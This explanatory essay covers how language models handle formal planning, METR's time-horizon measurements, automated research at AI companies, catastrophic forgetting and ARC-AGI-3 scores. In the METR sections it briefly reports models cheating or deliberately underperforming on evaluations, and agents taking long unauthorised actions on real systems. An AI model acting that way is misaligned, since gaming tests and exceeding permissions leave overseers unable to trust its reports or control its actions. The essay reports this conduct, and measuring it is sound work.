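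Other tests of obfuscated planning give very different scores. On the obfuscated Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench, Jiang and colleagues measured 6.2% for GPT-5.2, 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 82.0% for GLM-5. La Malfa and colleagues, who used another language model to grade the answers, measured 33% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Gemini-3-flash. These tasks are far smaller than the ones on which GPT-5 solved 12 of 45, so difficulty cannot explain GPT-5.2's poor result. Differences in prompts or in how much the models reasoned before answering may explain part of it. One model's failure on obfuscated tasks is weak evidence about language models in general.

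### Cost and guarantees

The classical planner Scorpion Maidu ran on a single processor core, and such planners often finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, even when they solve as many tasks. A company that routes thousands of deliveries a day and has already described its problem formally would therefore gain little by replacing its planner with Gemini.

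Language models are also neither sound nor complete, meaning they can produce invalid plans and miss valid ones. A validator can discard the invalid plans, but it can't find the missed ones, so a model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. This matters in security work, where an analyst may want proof that no sequence of steps leads an attacker to a protected machine. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their test doesn't show whether the newest models produce plans for impossible tasks less often than o1-preview did. They also didn't ask for the shortest plans, on which they say classical planners keep a decisive advantage.

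Some evidence suggests that judging what is possible is a separate weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change. They were hardly better at judging which facts could ever become true, or which must be true at some point in every plan. Keeping notes in files on visited states and dead ends usually didn't raise overall accuracy. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may not have the same weakness.

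### "Pattern matchers cannot plan"

The early failures seemed to confirm a short argument:

1. A system that only matches patterns cannot plan.
2. Language models only match patterns.
3. Therefore language models cannot plan.

The argument is valid, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro planned when it solved 245 new tasks, at least one premise is false. Which one depends on what "matches patterns" means.

If it describes how developers train the model, first to predict text and then to reach correct results, premise 2 is more or less true by definition. The results then refute premise 1, because a system built this way found valid plans, some of them hundreds of steps long.

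It could instead mean that the model can only reuse sequences resembling those in its training data. That makes premise 1 plausible, since a new task with hundreds of blocks has no stored answer. But premise 2 then becomes a claim about what trained models do, and success on obfuscated tasks counts against it. The sceptics had begun to limit this premise in 2024, when Valmeekam and colleagues called earlier language models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner", although they could only guess how OpenAI had trained it. The argument is still fairly strong if it is limited to models without reasoning training, as GPT-4.1's results show.

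If only systematic search with guaranteed answers counts as planning, then language models do not plan, but neither do people, who arrange journeys and weddings without proving that the arrangements will work. Someone could use this definition to keep both premises, but could not then use the argument to show that people have an ability that language models lack.

### Recalled domains and new ones

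A more serious reply is that the models recalled the domains. The tasks were new, so the models could not have memorised the plans, but they could have memorised methods, since researchers have written about Blocksworld for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and building the goal from there, a well-known strategy that needs almost no search.

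Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of recall in Gemini's written reasoning on obfuscated tasks. Gemini regularly recognised four of the domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never named the other four. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recall explained its success, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may use something it learned in training without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

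A domain that didn't exist when developers trained the model is a better test. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, wrote one called Ring and Peg, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. DeepSeek v4 Flash, prompted only to reason step by step, solved 29 of the 30 tasks. It did worse on the long-established domains in the same test, solving 60% of tasks on the Tower of Hanoi and 56% on Satellite. If the model were relying on recall, we would expect it to do better on the older domains, but Ring and Peg may be easier, and moving rings between pegs is not a new idea. Across the four domains, the model failed every task with more than 100 objects, sometimes because it refused to write a plan.

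The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a small model. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten domains. It solved 82.9% of new tasks in those domains and none of the 500 tasks from two others. Rewarding the model for plans that passed the validator did not help. It had learned to solve tasks in the ten domains but had not learned to plan in general. This result is only weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far larger and was trained far more broadly, and Belcamino and colleagues limit their conclusion to the configurations they tried.

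Failure on new domains can also come from how a system represents a task. *GADAR* (2026) compared two learned planners that are not language models. The version that identified actions and relations by name solved no tasks in domains it had not been trained on. The version that took a description of each domain as input solved 4% to 68% of tasks, depending on the domain. A planner that learns from examples is therefore not necessarily limited to the domains it was trained on, though the weaker scores fall far short of general competence.

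The clearest way to test whether leading models are planning or recalling would be to give them large tasks in randomly generated domains. *Reasoning Core* (2025) already provides a tool that generates the objects, actions, preconditions and effects of such domains at random.

### Letting a planner do the search

A language model can plan as part of a hybrid system. In one kind, the model proposes plans and a verifier rejects faulty ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired o1 with a verifier, which improved the results and ensured that the combined system returned only correct plans.

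In a different kind of hybrid, the model translates an ordinary description into PDDL and a classical planner solves the formal task. The model saves people from writing PDDL by hand, which takes expertise, and the planner searches through states, which is what planners do best. La Malfa and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 100% on PlanBench's logistics tasks and from 33% to 100% on obfuscated Blocksworld. Gemini-3-flash gained nothing, because it already scored about 97% alone. On hard Sokoban puzzles, the hybrid lowered Gemini's score from 76% to 68%. All but the largest of these differences are uncertain, because the language model that graded PlanBench answers gave totals up to 10 percentage points apart when it graded the same answers again.

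Laule and colleagues avoided this problem by executing each plan in a simulator. Their hybrid, PDDLCoder, solved 89.6% of 106 tasks, while the same model solved 74.5% when it planned directly. Two earlier hybrids solved fewer than half. Most of their failures came from invalid PDDL or formal tasks that didn't match the description, so adding a planner helps only if the model can describe the problem correctly.

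Changing the names in a task makes no difference to a classical planner, but in a hybrid system it affects the model that writes the planner's input. *EvoPlan* (2026), a hybrid built on the open model Qwen3-32B, solved 99.7% of Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 74% to 79% with changed names. Direct planning solved none of the tasks with changed names. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports that a trained hybrid lost only about 5 to 8 points on domains left out of its training, with the largest losses on obfuscated domains.

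A language model can also write a planner. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write and improve a short program for each domain, at an average cost of $1.82. The programs then solved new tasks in about half a second each. They scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners and 0.64 for a model reasoning step by step. This approach removes most of the running cost because the language model is used once per domain instead of once per task.

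A hybrid's guarantee covers only the formal task that the language model wrote. In the Ring and Peg domain, language models often left out the rule that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another one, so the planner returned a plan that was valid in PDDL but physically impossible. PDDLCoder has a second model compare each plan with the original description to catch such mistakes, and without this check its success in that domain fell from 93% to 40%. The check works only if the description makes clear what counts as a mistake, and descriptions of longer work with loosely stated goals often don't.

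## Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

A formal planning task comes with a list of every possible action and an exact definition of success, but most work has neither. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails on long documents has to decide along the way what to try, which results to believe and when to stop. Such work is also hard to test, because it can take days and often only an experienced person can judge the result. So far, researchers have been much better at measuring how AI handles long tasks than how it handles tasks that need judgement.

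### How to compute a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing trades took 8 hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

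Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance of success. Fitting sets h and β, much as training set the parameters of the bank's fraud detector. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes p fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

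OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). o3 would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 27.5 minutes, which is therefore its 80% horizon, and on 19% of tasks that take them eight hours. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

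The 110 minutes are a person's working time, not how long o3 ran. The figure also doesn't mean that o3 could do everything a person can do in under two hours.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, and the 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues also read through failed attempts by two models, and found that GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, but o1's failures were on harder tasks.

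### Why the estimates became unstable

The curve can only locate a horizon precisely if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. The original horizons relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set from January as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence to rule out a much longer horizon. With intervals this wide, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

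METR can add longer tasks, but someone has to write them and pay people to attempt them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000. Timing two engineers on a month-long task takes two months of skilled work and gives only one point on the curve.

METR uses automated monitors to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform, but it still has to decide how to count a run that reached the target score by cheating. Suppose a model reaches the target in 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, and cheats in a third of the runs that reach it. If β is again 1, its horizon estimated from these tasks alone would be 24 hours if the cheating runs count as successes, and less than 11 hours if they count as failures.

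The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about them. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. This is a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, with code written almost entirely by AI, but the result makes sense. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affected only the hardest tasks, for instance because more skilled people attempted them, could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this.

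Whose times are measured matters even more than these figures suggest. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

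In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalise mistakes. These objections limit what we can infer from the increase from two seconds to several hours on the same kind of test, but they don't explain it away.

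Kwa and colleagues had partly tested this. They rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A program scored all these tasks, so the comparison excluded work that only a person can judge.

A task's length is less of an obstacle for agents when the goal is clear. In April 2026 METR announced early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines. The goal was clear because the copy had to do what the original program did. Agents under test in 2026 also carried out long unauthorised actions on real systems, and METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of one such incident.

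### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies also give their agents real research work, which is closer to the tasks Witkin has in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

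OpenAI's follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish such tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

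These results can be roughly compared with METR's benchmark by using its formula. Placing the two October figures at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and he calls the benchmark charts badly misleading.

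Much of that gap could come from which people researchers time. Naam accepts that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The largest such ratio that Kwa and colleagues measured, 18, would leave a factor of about two. The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also extrapolated from a general capability score, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the newest models well. Agents probably perform worse on real research than on benchmarks, but by much less than 33 times.

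Success also varied widely with the kind of work. In the table, the figures for specific tasks come from OpenAI, and those for broader categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
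| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

None of these figures covers having good ideas, the most open-ended part of research. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two models had come from. Infobae reports that those who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

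These recollections come from inside a company with a product to sell, and it is hard to say who contributed what in a conversation. But some of the same researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close checking. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 tests some of this more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new tests include some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are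 more open-ended. It reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR employees did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's own staff. In that case, the designs would have improved over the year while the number judged useful stayed at zero, so that number is a poor measure of how fast models are improving.

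In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, which was limited to ten business days of access. Such ratings are a less certain standard than whether a program runs. A model may score badly because it reasons poorly or because it disagrees, perhaps sensibly, with the people who rated the arguments. The evaluation-design task avoids some of this difficulty because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know whether they would use one.

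Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert may need hours to assess a single research proposal.

### Progress at Anthropic

In a different kind of study, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops Claude, between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI development. They had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

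METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's range for this figure as 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Most of that came from AI assisting researchers rather than working autonomously, so the study is better evidence that AI is useful to people who have research judgement than that AI has such judgement itself.

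Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on companies because it depends on them for access.

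The causes of the acceleration are also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's result but notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, so the case against that explanation depends on unreleased models.

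METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. On average, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because how fast one person works doesn't show how fast the whole company does.

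There is good reason to distrust such self-reports, but controlled experiments have become harder to run. An earlier METR trial found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers. A follow-up suggested that newer models made developers faster, but some developers declined to take part or left out work they expected AI to speed up. METR now considers that design unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed.

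### Does skill at verifiable tasks carry over?

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check each attempt, as in mathematics and programming, whereas the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

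Training on verifiable tasks could still help with other work, because some of the skills it rewards, such as noticing a mistake and trying something else, are useful in almost any field. The higher ratings for evaluation design are the best evidence that training transfers in this way, because the quality of an evaluation can't be checked automatically. The rising success rates on OpenAI's research tasks also suggest that it does, although those tasks were mostly well defined. METR found similar growth in time horizons across nine benchmarks that included science, robotics and self-driving, but this is weaker evidence because every benchmark has to be scored, whatever its field.

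The best evidence on the other side is that models can pass automatic checks and still do work that people reject. METR found that many code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, would not have been merged into the projects. If automatic tests miss part of what makes code good, training a model to pass them may not teach it that part. Codex was credited with few ideas and no useful evaluation design, which suggests that the same is true of research.

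OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work does not clearly support either side. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, where quality is largely a matter of opinion, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models, where a program can at least partly test the result. Researchers may accept a passable summary more readily than passable code. The models' skill at communication may also come from earlier stages of training rather than from verifiable tasks.

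To separate these influences, a developer could further train a copy of a model on verifiable tasks alone, then ask experts to judge open-ended work from the original and the copy without knowing which produced it. Comparing successive commercial models cannot separate them, because developers usually change the data, model size and harness at the same time.

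## Adapting to a new context

Carrying skill over from one kind of task to another is part of adaptation, which DARPA assigned to a future third wave of AI. Adaptation covers four abilities, and a nurse who moves to a new hospital needs all of them. On her first day she reads a notice that visitors must leave by seven, and at seven she sends them home. During the first week she works out from people's reactions that one surgeon wants a phone call and another a written message. She can insert a drip as well as before, because her skill transfers to slightly different equipment. A month later she still remembers what she learned in the first week.

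Adaptation can mean working out the situation from the current input, inferring unstated rules by trial and error, transferring skill between domains, or retaining what was learned. An AI system may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a chatbot can follow a written rule perfectly in one conversation and retain nothing of it in the next.

### Three ways to take in something new

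In-context learning uses information in the current input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If a prompt explains that "blick" means a broken umbrella, the model can use the word correctly in its next sentence, because every prediction depends on the whole input. A language model can therefore adapt to the situation its input describes. If the input also records what the model tried and what happened, the model can work out unstated rules in the same way. The learning is lost when the software that manages the input clears it.

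Stored notes last longer because the harness saves them as text in a file or database. A search program later adds the relevant passages to the model's input. One common method turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current request. Notes let a system keep what it has learned, as long as the information was saved and the search finds it.

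Developers can also change the parameters by training the model further. Parameters can store skills that nobody could put into words, and broad training is the main source of transfer between domains. Continual learning means changing the parameters during use while keeping the system's older abilities, which are hard to preserve.

### How new training erases old skills

The problem appears in a simplified version of the bank's fraud detector, which scores each log-in as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the device is new and x₂ is 1 if the log-in comes from abroad. All the frauds in the original data came from new devices abroad and should score 1. The detector's learned weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, give them that score.

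Then many customers buy new phones and use them at home. These log-ins are genuine and should score 0, but the detector gives them 1. The bank trains it on the new log-ins alone. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ drops to 0.9, then to 0.81, and eventually to nearly 0. Because x₂ is 0 in all the new examples, w₂ never changes. The detector now handles the new phones correctly, but it also gives the frauds from abroad a score of 0.

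Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would have handled both groups. Training did not find those values because the loss no longer included the old frauds, so nothing pushed w₂ up. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A large network also uses the same parameters for many skills, so training it on a new task can damage the others.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In this case, that would move the parameters to 0 and 1, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. The developer can instead penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, but this makes the new task harder to learn. A third option is to put each new skill in a small set of extra parameters, which requires a way to choose the right set. Companies also have reason to be careful because they usually serve one set of parameters to all their customers, so a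 model that learned from one customer's documents might reveal them to another.

### From grids to games

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles mainly test whether a system can infer an unstated rule. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to produce the missing half of another pair. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps. The second grid is the same except that the inside of every closed outline is yellow. The solver has to notice that only closed outlines are filled, then colour in a new grid the same way.

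The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to work through a puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while it takes the test, reached 53.5%. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%.

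The leading models now score close to the maximum on both versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second in November 2026. Some of this rise probably reflects practice. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the colour code of ARC puzzles (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models had probably trained on many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Under Chollet's definition, that practice counts as experience, so the same score represents lower efficiency than it would without the practice.

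ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In the game ls20, the player moves through a maze. Stepping on a switch changes a symbol on a distant part of the screen, so the player has to notice the change, connect it with the switch and work out why it matters. Random moves complete the first level about once in 355 attempts. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones, so a player who reached level 4 by luck would struggle there.

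### Scoring against people

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it used, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Only moves count, so the agent can reason for any length of time between them. Later levels have more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and completes no more levels would score 25% overall, or (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15.

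A player who often succeeds, but slowly, can therefore get a low score, and most people would not get a perfect score. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

When the test was released in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best result in the paper's April revision is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under a stricter baseline taken from the second-best of ten players. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

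### Seeing, inferring or planning?

Banwait, an independent researcher, thinks the early failures were largely failures of perception. Models receive the games as thousands of numbers, whereas people see a picture. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the numbers alone, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image of the screen, and 12 with a description of the layout as well. When it could also write programs, it finished in 6, compared with about 10 for people.

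These were single trials on one level, so they show only that the format can matter. *ARC-AGI-3* reaches the opposite conclusion from a different test. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which suggests that the model could process the games well enough once it had a good strategy. But on a game the harness's builders had not seen, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The two findings are compatible if the harness handled some of the perception.

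Banwait also tried a harder level of ls20 with a briefing that explained what each object did. Gemini failed without the briefing and finished in 6 actions with it. This is evidence that the model could plan, but the briefing removed the need to infer the rules as well as the need to perceive objects correctly. Perceiving an object is different from knowing what it does, which a player usually has to find out by trying it. On 23 games not used to develop it, Banwait's own program reconstructed the layout perfectly, but its guesses from a single frame about what objects did were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

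### Memory between moves

By July, OpenAI had a different explanation for its models' low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though it kept the model's past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character per cell, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

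OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's private reasoning and another, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games, which are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on those games under the official harness.

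Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. In a response quoted in The Decoder, he said that harnesses designed for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now reports two figures, one using its Standard harness and one using the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter uses a company's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

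| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so how the adapter handled the record of earlier moves may have mattered as much as the reasoning it kept.

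Both figures measure a model with a harness, so what matters is whether the harness contributes knowledge of the games. The Duke harness contained a strategy that people had worked out. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategy. It does let the model remember its earlier reasoning, but the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their earlier thinking too. On that basis, 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra, in the form customers use, can learn a game.

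ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard score too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the games would require, and deciding what to write down is part of using memory well. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as a comparison of models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It also cannot inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so outsiders have to trust that nothing else in the system helps the model.

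Whichever harness one prefers, comparisons have to use scores from the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Astra's advantage over people in number of actions also comes from the Provider Adapter. With it, Astra at maximum effort used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually needs no more actions than people do. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. Astra was much more expensive than people, however. Its best Standard run cost about $475 per game (the total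 bill divided by 55 games), compared with roughly $13 for a human tester, plus $5 for each game completed.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. For November, it lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, because they are far above the 62.7% that Astra scored on the Standard harness. The games no longer distinguish between the best models, though they still set those models apart from the rest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first set of grid puzzles and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.81% on the games. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently easier for such models than working out which examples to collect.

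### Does the skill transfer?

The jump from 7.8% to 30.16% in July again raised the question of whether practice explained the gain, because Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize published the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also beat Opus 4.8 there, but by much less. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used.

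Results on the public games are even weaker evidence of transfer, since developers can study those games in advance. Banwait's system, which ran an open model on a single graphics processor, scored about 60% on the public games and 16.53% on hidden ones. The scoring formulas differ, and a nine-hour limit for the whole hidden set also lowered the hidden-game score. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any claim of general adaptation based on the public games alone. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, brought Opus 5 to 99.95%, according to its developers.

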